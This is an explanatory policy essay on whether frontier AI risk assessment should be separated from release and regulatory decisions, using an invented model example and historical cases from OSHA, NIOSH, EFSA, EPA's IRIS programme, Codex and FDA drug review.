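# Separating AI risk assessment from deployment and regulatory decisions

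## What does it mean to separate assessing a risk from deciding about it?

Risk assessment means estimating what harm something could cause, how likely that harm is, and how sure anyone can be of the estimate. Risk management means deciding what to do about the risk, including whether to accept it. Governments do both when they limit asbestos in workplaces or saccharin in food, and for more than forty years officials, scientists and companies have argued over whether the same people should do both. Frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time, now raise the question of whether the people who judge how dangerous a new model is should also decide if the public gets it.

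Much of the vocabulary comes from American chemical regulation. The National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983) divided risk assessment into four steps. Assessors ask whether a substance causes a given illness, how the rate of illness rises with the dose, and how much of the substance people encounter. Then they combine the answers into a description of the risk and its uncertainty. The report defined risk management as comparing possible actions and choosing one in light of economic, social, political and engineering considerations. Under this definition, risk management includes value judgements, such as whether a risk is acceptable.

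Acceptable risk, or risk tolerance, is the level of risk a decision-maker is willing to allow. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) recommends stating it as probability times severity per unit of time, and cites aviation as a model. The US Federal Aviation Administration allows less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Engineers can estimate whether an aircraft meets that limit, but they can't determine by measurement what the limit should be.

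AI researchers often use "risk management" to mean the whole process, including assessment. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) counts planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation as parts of it. Asking whether risk management should be kept separate from assessment makes sense only if the term has its narrower regulatory meaning, which covers just the decisions.

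### One model, from test to rule

Take an invented model, Heron, with invented figures. Its developer has finished training it and hopes to sell it.

The developer starts with capability evaluations, which test what a model can do, such as helping with a cyberattack. Testers give Heron 50 exercises in breaking into a mock company network, and it completes 31. That number is a finding. Another team with the same exercises, tools and number of attempts should get a similar result, and if they don't, more testing can probably uncover why.

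Developers often attach consequences to such scores in advance. A capability threshold is a level of capability at which a developer or a law requires stronger safeguards or a halt. According to Ziosi and colleagues, some developers withhold a model or stop its development when it reaches a threshold, while others set a series of thresholds, each of which brings in specific safety and security standards. Suppose Heron's developer set its threshold at 25 exercises out of 50. It is a finding that Heron has crossed the threshold, but the developer chose to set it at 25 and to attach safeguards to it instead of a halt.

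To estimate harm from a test score, assessors need a risk model, an account of the steps between what the AI can do and the damage that follows. Ziosi and colleagues describe a simple one, in which criminal groups use AI to collect email addresses from small and medium-sized firms, write malware and compose convincing phishing messages, so that attacks become more frequent and succeed more often. Heron's assessors quantify each step, partly by surveying security experts. They conclude that Heron would add about 50 successful attacks a year, though the number could be as low as 20 or as high as 120. At an average loss of $400,000 per attack, that would be $20 million in extra damage a year, with a range of $8 million to $48 million.

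This is also a finding, but a less certain one. Assessors never have enough evidence for an exact probability, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Risk Assessment and Regulation in the Federal Government*. Heron's assessors, for example, had to guess how many criminals would bother to use it. A risk assessment policy tells assessors, before they begin, how to fill such gaps, such as whether to use a middling guess or a cautious one. Under the Codex Alimentarius Commission's *Working Principles for Risk Analysis*, which guide an international body that sets food standards, risk managers write this policy in consultation with the assessors and other interested parties. The estimate therefore already depends on a choice, but anyone can see that choice if the policy is written down.

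Suppose the developer has committed itself to a tolerance of $30 million a year in added losses from cybercrime. The best estimate for Heron is below that limit, but the top of the range is well above it. A decider who goes by the best estimate will accept Heron, while one who wants to be nearly certain of staying under $30 million will refuse it, though the two may agree on every fact. The Codex Alimentarius Commission expressly gives this judgement to the risk manager, not the assessors. Ziosi and colleagues report that the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for a safety margin in the acceptance criteria to cover, for example, tests that failed to draw out a model's full ability and safeguards that users later get around. They add that developers often leave the margin out.

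Even a clear answer on whether the risk is acceptable leaves the release decision open. The developer can sell Heron to everyone, admit vetted customers first, add safeguards and test again, or shelve it. Expected revenue and a rival's launch date will influence that decision, but they should not influence the estimate of harm. The decider may ask the assessors how each option would change the risk. If they estimate that vetting customers would cut the added losses to between $3 million and $15 million, that estimate is part of the assessment, and the decider still has to choose whether to prefer the vetted release. By then, the developer's own engineers may well be using Heron. Ziosi and colleagues note that companies often use their most advanced systems internally first, and outsiders know far less about how developers make that decision.

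A government sets the public rule. Legislators might read the Heron assessment alongside others and require every developer whose model completes half of such exercises to vet its customers. They would use the same kind of findings as Heron's developer, but they would be deciding for all companies and would have to weigh matters that the developer could ignore, such as the burden on smaller competitors.

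### Separate reasoning and separate bodies

Conceptual separation means keeping findings and decisions distinct in the reasoning and the documents, whoever does the work. Heron's developer could do this by having one team write two documents. The assessment would give the $8 million to $48 million range and explain how the team reached it, and the release memo would explain why the company went ahead anyway. A critic could then accept the assessment and dispute the memo, or the reverse.

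Organisational separation means giving assessment and decision to different bodies, and it comes in degrees. At the other extreme is integration, where one body does both. According to the National Research Council, American agencies had tried much of this range by around 1980. In the early 1970s the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplaces, adopted assessments from a separate research institute. From 1976 a single directorate inside OSHA both assessed risks and drew up all the early options for managing them. The Food and Drug Administration's Bureau of Foods was in between. Its assessors worked in the same bureau as the people who wrote and enforced the regulations, but in a different office.

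Either form of separation can exist without the other. If an outside laboratory tests Heron and reports only that it is "safe", the bodies are separate, but the laboratory has chosen an acceptable level of risk without stating it. An agency that does both jobs can still keep careful records of where its findings stop and its preferences start. The 1983 committee wanted conceptual separation and advised against moving assessment out of the agencies.

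### Independent of whom?

People who ask for an "independent" assessor may mean one who is independent of the decider, so that whoever will act on a finding cannot shape it. Or they may mean one who is independent of the company being assessed, so that the firm with a product at stake has no power over the people judging it. Article 6 of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 178/2002* (2002), the EU's general food law, calls for assessment in an "independent, objective and transparent manner", but that sentence doesn't specify whom the assessor should be independent of. The Codex Alimentarius Commission has one principle that separates assessors from risk managers and another that requires experts to be independent of the interests involved, with any conflict declared publicly.

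A body that assesses risk can be independent of the companies being regulated without being independent of whoever decides what to do about the risk. The OSHA directorate was independent of the companies it regulated, in the sense that its staff worked for the government. But it was not independent of the decider, because the people estimating the risk also drafted the options for dealing with it.

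An example of the reverse case is the internal audit function that Campos and colleagues recommend for AI developers, a unit shielded from peer pressure and able to challenge management's decisions. An auditor in that unit at Heron's developer could contradict the executives who want to launch, though the company would still be paying her salary.

Congress tried to secure both kinds of independence in 1981, when it required the Consumer Product Safety Commission to consult a panel of seven scientists before making rules on a product that might cause cancer, birth defects or gene mutations. Nominees could not be government employees or have financial ties to any maker or seller of consumer products. The panel still depended on the Commission in practice. The Commission chose the seven members from a list of 21 nominees, and the panel had to go through the Commission to get information from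 third parties, as the National Research Council noted.

### Two deciders

Separating assessment from decision is more complicated for AI because the developer decides whether to release a model, while the government decides what rules apply to it. In aviation, a public authority, not the manufacturer, decides how much risk of catastrophe is tolerable. Campos and colleagues think regulators should do the same for AI, through democratically legitimate processes. Their early 2025 paper described developers as setting this limit implicitly through their choice of safeguards, in a form most outsiders could not interpret.

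"Separate the assessor from the decider" can therefore mean two different reforms. Applied to the developer, it means that whoever estimates Heron's harm should not answer to the executives who want to sell it. The developer is both the decider and the company being assessed, so an evaluator with no ties to it has both kinds of independence. Applied to the government, it means that someone independent of the officials who write the rules should make the estimate. A regulator's in-house scientists don't meet that standard even if they have no ties to Heron's developer, while a consultancy paid by the developer does. People who agree that AI needs separation may therefore want different institutions. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, tests models for the government and has no power over their release, so it is separate from the developer's decision, but whether it is separate enough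 from the government's own decisions is a different question.

### The case for and the case against

The main argument for separation is that it protects findings from the decision-maker's wishes. An executive with a launch date could push down the earlier guess about how many criminals would use Heron without falsifying anything, just by repeatedly asking whether 120 extra attacks is really plausible. A minister who has already promised a crackdown could push the same guess up. The National Academies' *Issues in Risk Assessment* (1993) notes that risk managers might want to regulate, or not to, for reasons that have nothing to do with science. Guidance from FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, likewise justifies separating the two functions as a way to preserve scientific integrity and reduce conflicts of interest.

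This argument is incomplete, because moving the guess to a separate assessor takes it away from the executive but leaves it to the assessor's discretion, which the 1993 volume also treats as a problem. The volume's remedy is a consistent risk assessment policy, which an agency can adopt without creating a second body.

Opponents of separation worry that assessors will produce findings that don't bear on the decision. For example, an outside body might spend four months establishing what Heron can do in anyone's hands. By then the developer might be considering a release only to vetted customers, which nobody has tested for. Critics whose views the National Research Council summarised argued that agencies reach decisions by consulting their specialists repeatedly as new options come up, which is harder when the specialists work in a separate institution. They also argued that the agency answerable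 for a decision needs responsibility for every part of it, including the risk estimate. Even the Codex Alimentarius Commission, which insists on separating the functions, calls interaction between assessors and managers essential.

When a decider talks to assessors, she can make the question clear, but she can also pressure them toward a particular answer. The Codex approach moves much of her influence to the start, through a clear mandate and a written policy, before anyone knows what the assessment will find. Before the first test, Heron's developer would have to list the release options it was considering and say how to fill gaps in the evidence. Writing such instructions seems workable for a food additive that resembles many earlier ones, but harder for a model whose abilities nobody has yet observed.

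## How well have separate risk assessors worked in other fields?

People who want risk assessors and decision-makers in different institutions often cite the National Research Council's 1983 report, even though its committee advised against that reform.

The complaints about federal agencies that led to the report resemble some made in AI policy debates. According to the National Research Council's summary, critics said that regulators who had already made up their minds slanted the science to support their decisions. They also said that agencies expecting to end up in court overstated the risks of whatever they chose to regulate and understated the risks of what they didn't. Critics also doubted that agencies could hire and keep good scientists.

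Two detailed proposals for a central science body followed. In 1979 the American Industrial Health Council, an industry group, proposed a panel of 15 part-time scientists under the National Academy of Sciences. The panel's assessments would not have bound agencies, but anyone who disagreed with them would have had to rebut them. A bill known as H.R. 638, which Representative William Wampler first introduced in February 1980, would have created a National Science Council with 15 full-time members. Any party to a formal case before an agency could have sent the council a scientific dispute, and the agency would have had to accept the council's answer, due within 90 days. Congress asked for a study of the idea, which led to the 1983 report.

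The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had already tried something similar on a small scale. In 1975 it adopted rules for boards of inquiry, panels of three independent scientists who would hear a dispute and issue a preliminary decision. By 1983 it had used the procedure once, for the sweetener aspartame. The parties argued at length over who should sit on the board and whether its members were objective, and the process took more than a year. The board concluded that the FDA should not approve aspartame. The FDA's commissioner rejected that conclusion, questioned the board's science and corrected its reading of the law.

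### What the 1983 committee recommended

The committee's first recommendation was conceptual separation, to protect the credibility of the assessment. If people see the cost of a rule affecting the science, they stop trusting the assessment, and the decision may lose legitimacy. The committee thought even the appearance of influence could have these effects.

The committee wanted agencies to protect the distinction through procedure. An agency would write a detailed assessment before deciding whether to regulate, publish it, and explain each assumption it had used to fill a gap. Independent scientists would review the assessment before the agency announced what it intended to do, because by then the agency would in practice have made its choice. All agencies would follow the same guidelines for drawing conclusions from incomplete data. In the 1993 National Academies volume, committee member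 D. Warner North wrote that most of the report's recommendations were about how to summarise science for the people managing risks.

The committee had three objections to moving assessors out of the agencies. It had compared agencies with different structures and found no sign that any one structure produced better or more honest assessments. It had also seen mismatched agendas, delayed rules and other problems where assessors and regulators worked in different organisations. And it thought the problem was mostly a lack of data about the hazards, which reorganising the agencies would not fix.

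The National Research Council committee also concluded that many steps in an assessment mix science and policy, which made a purely scientific body harder to envisage. For example, a panel of outside scientists reviewed drafts by the Carcinogen Assessment Group, a unit in the research office of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The panel disputed how much to infer from liver tumours in mice, and questioned the use of a single mathematical model to estimate the effects of low doses from high ones. It thought these were scientific questions, but EPA's staff thought the agency could settle them by choosing to be cautious, and had done so in its guidelines. A separate body would have to make such policy choices too, and would need some form of political accountability for them.

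The committee firmly rejected risk assessment by bodies wholly outside the regulatory agencies, but it did not defend integration in general. It said its review could not determine the best degree of separation for any particular agency, and it recommended no single arrangement. It also admitted that it had little data and had relied heavily on its members' own experience, so its failure to find an advantage for any structure is weak evidence that structure doesn't matter.

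### NIOSH recommends, OSHA sets the limit

The committee's main example of full separation was American workplace regulation. In 1970 Congress created OSHA, in the Department of Labor, and the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), in what is now the Department of Health and Human Services. NIOSH reviews the evidence on a workplace hazard and recommends a standard. OSHA decides whether to issue one and what it requires.

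By May 1982 NIOSH had sent OSHA documents with recommendations on nearly 100 subjects, from acetylene to logging. Congress had intended a close link between these recommendations and OSHA's standards, but relatively few led to a standard. Before 1976, according to the National Research Council, NIOSH's director and staff chose the subjects with little or no input from OSHA, so NIOSH often studied subjects that OSHA hadn't asked about. OSHA then built up its own scientific staff, which left the government with two bodies assessing the same kinds of risk.

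OSHA sometimes took decades to act on NIOSH's findings. In 1974, NIOSH recommended a limit of 50 micrograms per cubic metre of air for silica, a mineral dust that scars the lungs of miners and construction workers. OSHA adopted that limit in 2016. NIOSH sent OSHA its document on hexavalent chromium, which causes lung cancer, in 1975. OSHA issued a new limit in 2006, after a federal court ordered it to act.

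Separation does not account for all of those years. In a 1980 case about benzene, the Supreme Court required OSHA to show that a risk was significant before regulating it, and OSHA must also show that industry can feasibly comply. The Government Accountability Office found in 2012 that OSHA took more than seven years on average to issue a standard, and blamed procedural requirements, changing priorities and the demands of the courts. A merged agency would have faced the same obstacles. Separation probably added to the delay because NIOSH could finish a document that OSHA had no plans to use, and OSHA had no deadline for responding to it.

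It is also unclear whether NIOSH's separation from OSHA kept policy out of its science. Its documents covered engineering controls as well as health effects and ended with a recommended standard, so they went well beyond risk assessment. NIOSH also had no written guidelines for judging risk. The 1983 committee said this obscured which of NIOSH's conclusions were scientific, and found it difficult to tell whether the separation had kept economic considerations out.

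### The European Food Safety Authority

After the crisis over BSE, or mad cow disease, the European Union adopted the kind of separation that the American committee had rejected. In Britain, the ministry responsible for food safety was also responsible for the farming industry, and ministers had reassured the public about beef for years before conceding in 1996 that the disease had probably spread to people. The EU's general food law of 2002 created the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) as a separate assessor. EFSA's scientific panels give opinions on additives, pesticides, genetically modified crops and other products. The European Commission then drafts a decision and representatives of the member states vote on it. EFSA cannot approve or ban anything, whereas the UK's Food Standards Agency and France's ANSES each combine assessment with some decision-making powers.

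Decision-makers' discretion after an EFSA opinion depends on the legal test. In 2021 EFSA concluded that it could no longer consider titanium dioxide, a white colouring, safe as a food additive. It had not shown that the additive harms people, but it could not rule out damage to DNA and so could not set a safe daily intake. EU law allows only additives that are safe at the proposed level of use, so EFSA's conclusion left the Commission little to decide, although the formal decision was the Commission's. The EU banned the additive the following year.

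The risks of the weedkiller glyphosate were more disputed. In March 2015 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified it as probably carcinogenic to humans. That November EFSA concluded that it was unlikely to pose a carcinogenic hazard. The cancer agency relied on public studies, including studies of commercial mixtures, while EFSA also weighed unpublished company studies and concentrated on the active ingredient. After a long dispute the EU renewed glyphosate's approval in 2017 for five years, though the law allowed up to 15. In 2023 EFSA found no critical areas of concern but listed several gaps in the data. The member states did not reach a qualified majority for or against renewal, and the Commission renewed the approval for ten years.

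In these cases, anyone could see what the scientists had concluded and what the politicians did next. It was harder to establish who was responsible for the decision, because EFSA could reply that it did not make it, a government could abstain, and the Commission could point to EFSA's opinion.

#### Who supplies the studies

EFSA was independent of the deciders but still relied on companies for evidence. A firm that wants approval for a pesticide or additive must provide the data, and it usually commissions and pays for the safety studies. There are reasonable arguments for this arrangement. The company stands to profit, so it should pay to show that its product is safe, and laboratories must follow official rules on how they run tests and keep records. But a company could start several studies and submit only those with favorable results. For years outsiders also struggled to check the work,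 because companies claimed that their studies were confidential.

More than a million people signed a European citizens' initiative against glyphosate in 2017. One of its demands was that pesticide approvals rest only on published studies commissioned by public authorities. The EU's transparency regulation, adopted in 2019 and in force for new applications since March 2021, stopped short of that:

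- Applicants and laboratories must notify EFSA of a study before it starts. If a company leaves out a notified study, or submits one it never notified, without a good reason, EFSA can treat the application as invalid and the company faces a delay.
- EFSA publishes the non-confidential studies early in the process and asks the public if other relevant data exist.
- The Commission can, in exceptional cases, have EFSA commission its own studies to verify the evidence, and it can send inspectors to laboratories.

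The company still chooses and pays the laboratory, but it now can't hide an unfavourable study as easily, and critics can reanalyse the data without going to court first. The duty to notify is probably the cleverest part of the reform, because it catches selective reporting without requiring a public body to pay for thousands of tests. It would do less to catch a study that the company designed to miss a problem.

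### IRIS, and the long wait for formaldehyde

EPA tried a milder form of separation within the agency. Its Integrated Risk Information System (IRIS) program assessed whether chemicals cause harm and at what dose. EPA's offices for air, water, waste and chemicals added their own estimates of how much of a chemical people encounter, then decided what to regulate.

EPA created IRIS in 1985 so that its offices would stop using inconsistent figures for the same chemical. According to *Future Development and Use of Risk Assessments* (Fotouhi 2026), those offices wrote the assessments themselves for the first decade, and agency-wide groups reviewed them. In 1996 EPA moved the writing to its Office of Research and Development, which issued no regulations, and added outside peer review and public comment. In 2004 the White House budget office began coordinating other agencies' reviews of the assessments.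 EPA took over that coordination in 2009 and adopted a 13-step process that was supposed to be faster.

EPA's assessment of formaldehyde, a gas given off by some wood products, went through almost all of this. EPA began updating its estimate of the cancer risk in the late 1990s and published a draft in 2010. In 2011 a committee of the National Academies criticised the draft's methods and the clarity of its reasoning, and proposed changes to the whole programme. EPA's leadership suspended the work in 2018. It resumed in 2021, another Academies committee largely supported a new draft in 2023, and EPA published the final assessment in August 2024, about 25 years after the update began. Within months, EPA's chemicals office drew on the assessment in finding that formaldehyde posed an unreasonable risk to health.

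Some of that delay was needed to improve the work, since the draft that the Academies criticised in 2011 had real faults. But the suspension had nothing to do with scientific review. IRIS's separate place in the research office did not prevent it, because that office answered to the same administrator as the rest of the agency. Centralising the toxicity estimate may even have made it a more attractive target, since a company that expects to be regulated under several environmental laws can fight the one estimate on which all the rules depend instead of fighting each rule.

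In January 2025, more than 80 industry groups asked EPA's new administrator to end regulators' reliance on the research office's assessments, according to Inside Climate News' *Dismantling of EPA’s Scientific Research Arm Fulfills Key Chemical Industry Goal*. In April, the National Association of Manufacturers complained that IRIS did not follow normal rulemaking procedures and that regulators used it to justify overly burdensome rules. The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *EPA Eliminated Office of Research and Development* (2026) reports that EPA began reassigning the research office's scientists in September 2025. Thomas Burke, a former senior official in that office, had already told Undark (2025) that it looked as if "the polluters won".

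In April 2026 EPA's deputy administrator, David Fotouhi, handed IRIS's work to the regulatory offices. Old assessments remain public, with a disclaimer that they cover only the first two of the four steps in a risk assessment and are not necessarily suitable as regulatory limits. Offices that used them must review that use, so the formaldehyde figure is in question again. Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, describes the change as part of a broader move from centralised assessment to separate toxicity values for each programme.

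Fotouhi's best argument, which the 1983 committee would have recognised, is that the office that applies a law should make the judgments involved in estimating a dangerous dose. These include how large a margin to leave for uncertainty, which bodily changes count as harmful, and which group of people matters most, and he argues that the answers depend on what each law requires. He adds that staff in the regulatory offices complained of having little or no part in IRIS assessments, and that reconciling the results with their own legal duties delayed rules. The 1983 committee reported a similar problem before IRIS existed, when EPA's Office of Toxic Substances avoided the Carcinogen Assessment Group, apparently in part because the group took too long.

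His evidence of exaggerated risk is less convincing. He notes that critics faulted the IRIS value for ethylene oxide, a gas used to sterilise medical equipment, for being at least 10,000 times lower than the level that occurs naturally in the body. But the specific flaws he identifies in the calculation are two modelling choices that together made the value up to five times too low. A fivefold difference could matter a great deal to a sterilisation plant, but it is far smaller than a 10,000-fold one, and a comparison with natural levels doesn't by itself show how much cancer additional exposure causes.

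The 1983 committee also accepted that assessments contain policy choices, but concluded that every agency should follow common written guidelines for making them. Under the 2026 arrangement, EPA's air and water offices can make different choices about the same chemical, and each office decides how to publish its work. If those offices don't explain their assumptions clearly, EPA will have given up organisational separation without getting the conceptual separation that the committee wanted instead.

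### Codex: separate the tasks, keep talking

The Codex Alimentarius Commission tries to get the benefits of separating risk assessors from decision-makers without isolating them from each other. Expert committees run jointly by the UN's food agency and the World Health Organization assess risks, and member governments, meeting as the Commission, adopt the standards. The Codex principles require "functional separation" of these two jobs but describe a back-and-forth exchange between assessors and decision-makers. Assessors may, for example, ask the decision-makers to clarify the question.

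This arrangement depends on risk assessment policy, the deciders' written guidance on points the science doesn't settle. The 1983 committee had used the same phrase for the judgements made on those points, regardless of who made them or when. Codex changed it to mean instructions given before the assessment begins.

Under one common rule of this kind, toxicologists find the highest dose that does no observable harm to animals and divide it by 100: by ten because people may be more sensitive than the animals, and by ten again because some people are more sensitive than others. If the animal dose is 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, the acceptable daily intake for people is 0.5 milligrams per kilogram. No experiment shows that 100 is the right divisor for a new substance. But since the rule is older than the substance, nobody can accuse the assessors of picking the number to suit the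 manufacturer or its opponents.

The dispute over ractopamine showed that a rule can't anticipate everything. Farmers in some countries feed this drug to pigs and cattle to produce leaner meat. The Codex experts had a human study, so they didn't need to allow for differences between animals and people, but it had only six volunteers. They divided the dose that had no effect on the volunteers' hearts by 50, which combined the usual factor of ten for variation among people with a factor of five for the small size of the study. EFSA looked at the same study in 2009 and thought it was too weak to support any acceptable intake. In 2012 the Codex Commission adopted limits for ractopamine in meat by 69 votes to 67.

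The Codex arrangement did not produce agreement, even among scientists, and the vote reflected trade interests and attitudes to farming as well as the toxicology. But because the experts had written down the factor of five and their reason for it, governments that thought it too small could say exactly what they were disputing.

### What separation bought, and what it cost

The clearest benefit in these cases is a visible record. Outsiders can see the findings in EFSA's opinions, the IRIS assessments and the Codex experts' reports before, or at least apart from, the decisions based on them. The record also makes interference easier to spot. When EPA stopped work on formaldehyde, people noticed because the work was a named assessment.

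Credibility is a less certain benefit of separation, and may depend more on how well an assessment is documented than on how separate the assessors are. In the first of two FDA reviews of older medicines, the agency asked the National Research Council in 1966 to judge whether prescription drugs approved before 1962 worked. About 30 panels met in private, and many of their reports were only a paragraph or two long, with little explanation. For the second review, which began in 1972 and covered over-the-counter medicines, the FDA set up 17 panels of its own. They met in public 522 times over nine years and explained their conclusions in reports that sometimes ran to more than 1,000 pages. FDA staff did much of the drafting, so these panels were less separate from the agency than the earlier ones. Their assessments still won considerable acceptance, which the 1983 committee attributed to the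 public debate and thorough documentation. Manufacturers also accepted most of the earlier panels' verdicts, but they often fought the FDA with every legal means available when an important product was at stake.

The second review also shows that documentation takes time, whether or not risk assessment is separate from decision-making. Separate bodies add delays when the decision-maker has to wait for a report or rework it to fit the law. They also produce findings that nobody uses, as NIOSH did for much of the 1970s, because an assessor that chooses its own subjects may not choose ones that a regulator is ready to act on.

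Separate assessors are also vulnerable to budget cuts. Congress never authorised IRIS in law, so EPA could end its role with a memorandum. The regulatory offices, which have duties set by statute, took over its work. A founding law gives only limited protection. NIOSH has had one since 1970, but in April 2025 the health department sent layoff notices to most of its staff. It later withdrew many of them. An assessor that issues no permits and writes no rules can lose its staff without immediate legal consequences for the government, so cutting it is an easy way to save money or settle a grievance.

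None of this proves that separation caused the good or bad results, because governments didn't assign these structures at random. The EU created EFSA after a scandal, when public trust was already low, so a later rise or fall in trust could have many explanations. OSHA and EPA work under different laws and face different courts, and IRIS tended to get the chemicals that companies had most reason to fight over. EPA's 2026 reorganisation coincided with wider deregulation, so its effects will be just as hard to isolate. There is also no agreed measure of success. Regulators rarely learn how many cancers a chemical caused, so they can seldom check which assessor came closest, and a fast assessment that nobody challenges may be wrong. A fair test would give the same hazard and data to two teams, one inside the regulator and one outside, with identical instructions for filling gaps in the data.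 The 1983 committee had no such comparison, and none of the later cases provides one.

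## How well have bodies worked that both assess and decide?

Most agencies that license products both assess them and decide whether to approve them. The FDA judges whether a new medicine works and is safe, then decides whether a company can sell it. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does the same for aircraft designs. There is a lot of evidence about how this works, but much of it comes from inquiries into failures, which probably makes combining the two roles look worse than it is.

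### How the FDA reviews a drug

A company needs the FDA's permission before it can test an experimental drug on people in the United States. It runs the trials itself, usually over several years, and sends the agency the results. The FDA's physicians, statisticians, chemists and pharmacologists then assess whether the drug is safe and effective for its proposed use, what its label should say, and whether the manufacturing methods ensure its quality, according to the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG, *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns*, 2025). Senior officials in the same agency approve or reject the drug.

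Like the European Food Safety Authority, the FDA depends on studies that companies pay for, but it has strong powers to check them. Its statisticians can rerun a company's analyses using individual patients' results, and its inspectors visit factories and the clinics that ran the trials. If the evidence is too weak, the FDA can ask for another trial, and the company has to run one or give up on selling the drug. An assessor with no say over approval has to rely on someone else for this leverage.

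Combining the jobs also makes it easier to ask for the right evidence. The inspector general notes that companies can seek the agency's advice at critical points, such as before they move from small trials to large ones. The people who give that advice know what evidence the agency will need for its decision, which NIOSH's researchers did not.

### Advisers who vote but don't decide

The FDA partly separates assessment from decision by consulting advisory committees, which consist mostly of outside scientists. They discuss a drug in public and usually vote on it. The vote doesn't bind the agency, which also chooses when to call a meeting and what to ask.

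*Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) covers all 409 meetings of the FDA's advisory committees on human drugs from 2010 to 2021. The FDA's eventual action matched the majority vote in 262 of 298 cases, or 88%. Earlier studies cited in the paper found disagreement rates of 22% for 2008 to 2015 and 28% for new drugs between 1997 and 2006.

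When the FDA disagreed with a committee about a new drug, the agency was usually the one more willing to approve it. It eventually approved 20 of the 60 drugs that committees had voted against, and turned down only five of the 147 that they had supported. But in most of those 20 cases, the FDA did not simply overrule the committee. It had approved only 12% of the drugs a year after a negative vote, and the median wait for those it eventually approved was 700 days, long enough for a company to produce new evidence. The FDA seldom asked the committee to review that evidence.

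It's hard to tell from the 88% how much influence the committees have. They may persuade the FDA, or they may just predict what it would have done anyway. The agency could also arrange meetings to get the answer it wants. *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* partly tests this last possibility. About half the members at the 88 meetings it covers were temporary. Their recommendations matched the FDA's action 87.5% of the time, against 80.7% for permanent members, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The comparison is little help, though, in judging whether the FDA slants its questions.

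The committees also meet less often than they used to. Daval and colleagues counted 50 meetings in 2012 and 18 in 2021, and they cite a finding that the share of new drugs going to a committee before approval fell from over half in 2010 to 6% in 2021. When the decider chooses whether to seek outside advice, it can seek less of it without formally abolishing the committees.

### Aducanumab

The FDA's most controversial recent decision was to approve aducanumab, Biogen's Alzheimer's drug. The drug removes amyloid plaque, a build-up of protein in the brain. In March 2019 Biogen stopped two large trials after an independent committee found they were unlikely to show that the drug slowed patients' decline. Biogen later analysed more of the data and concluded that one trial had succeeded.

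FDA staff worked on the data with Biogen, the company that made the drug. According to the House Oversight and Energy and Commerce Committees' *The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (2022), they had at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges in a year, and the agency failed to record many of them properly. The FDA and Biogen also wrote a joint briefing document for the advisory committee. At one point FDA staff asked Biogen to move a paragraph the agency had drafted into the company's own section. The document did not adequately represent the disagreement inside the FDA, where statisticians worried that the trial results were inconsistent.

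In November 2020 no member of the FDA's advisory committee voted to recommend approving aducanumab, Biogen's Alzheimer's drug. An internal council of FDA experts also gave unfavourable feedback in April 2021. Three weeks later the agency told Biogen that it would consider the drug for accelerated approval, which doesn't require a company to show that a drug helps patients, only that its effect on some marker is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit. The marker for aducanumab was amyloid plaque. The FDA approved the drug in June 2021 for Alzheimer's disease at any stage, although the trials had covered only the early stages.

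The inspector general points out that neither the law nor the FDA defines how likely "reasonably likely" is. An official who says that a marker passes this test is therefore also deciding how much uncertainty patients should accept. There was a respectable case for accepting a lot, because no available drug slowed the disease. Trials of a related antibody, lecanemab, later found a modest slowing of decline, so relying on plaque was not unreasonable. But the FDA had spent nine months considering whether aducanumab itself helped patients, and it changed the question after its experts gave discouraging answers.

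The aducanumab case is weaker evidence for a separate assessor than it may seem, because the FDA already had statisticians and outside advisers who disagreed with the approval, and it overruled them. The more unusual problem was how closely the agency worked with Biogen, the drug's maker. AJMC (2025), a managed-care journal, reports that Biogen took the drug off the market in January 2024.

The inspector general reviewed 24 accelerated approvals and found similar concerns in two others: eteplirsen, for a muscle-wasting disease, and hydroxyprogesterone caproate, for preventing premature birth. The inspector general chose ten of the 24 drugs because people had already complained about them, so the review's rate of one in eight doesn't show how common such concerns are among all accelerated approvals. The FDA agreed to document its meetings with companies better but rejected a recommendation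 to define when its internal council must advise on an application.

An agency that approves a drug may later have to admit that it was wrong. The FDA approved hydroxyprogesterone caproate in 2011, and researchers reported in 2019 that it had not worked in a larger trial. The agency's drug centre proposed withdrawing approval in 2020, but the FDA didn't do so until 2023. The agency was willing to reverse itself, though its own procedures and the manufacturer's objections slowed the withdrawal.

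### Do deadlines make approvals less safe?

Since 1992 drug companies have paid fees towards the cost of FDA reviews, and in return the agency has promised to complete nine in ten of them on time. The deadline for a standard review was 12 months at first and 10 months after 1997. The deadline is six months for priority drugs, which offer a significant improvement over existing treatments.

Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, studied whether these deadlines affected the timing and quality of approvals. They first examined 1,034 new drugs approved between 1950 and 2008. Under the six-month deadline, a priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in its sixth month as in its fourth, and the approval rate fell nearly twelvefold by the eighth month. There was no such peak before 1992.

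They then took 337 drugs from the deadline era and compared those approved in the last two months before a deadline with the rest. They adjusted for the disease, the year the company applied, the drug's priority status, the number of existing drugs for the condition, and the company's experience. Drugs approved near the deadline had 3.27 times the odds of later receiving a black-box warning, the most serious kind on a US drug label, and 6.92 times the odds of being withdrawn for safety reasons. Carpenter and colleagues suggested that rushed reviewers had spent too little time at the end of the review discussing labels and how to manage the drug's risks.

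The FDA disputed an earlier version of this research in 2008. Its officials said they could not reproduce the numbers and that most drugs win approval at or just before the deadline anyway, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. CTV News' *FDA deadlines may impact drug safety* reported that the agency's own figures showed somewhat more withdrawals among drugs approved near the deadline, but that the difference was not statistically significant.

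Carpenter admitted missing four or five black-box warnings but stood by his conclusion. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports that, after correction, 15% of the 88 drugs approved soon before deadlines had a severe safety problem, compared with 5% of the 226 others. The original figures were 14% and 3%. The corrected percentages amount to roughly 13 and 11 drugs, so misclassifying a handful could change the result considerably.

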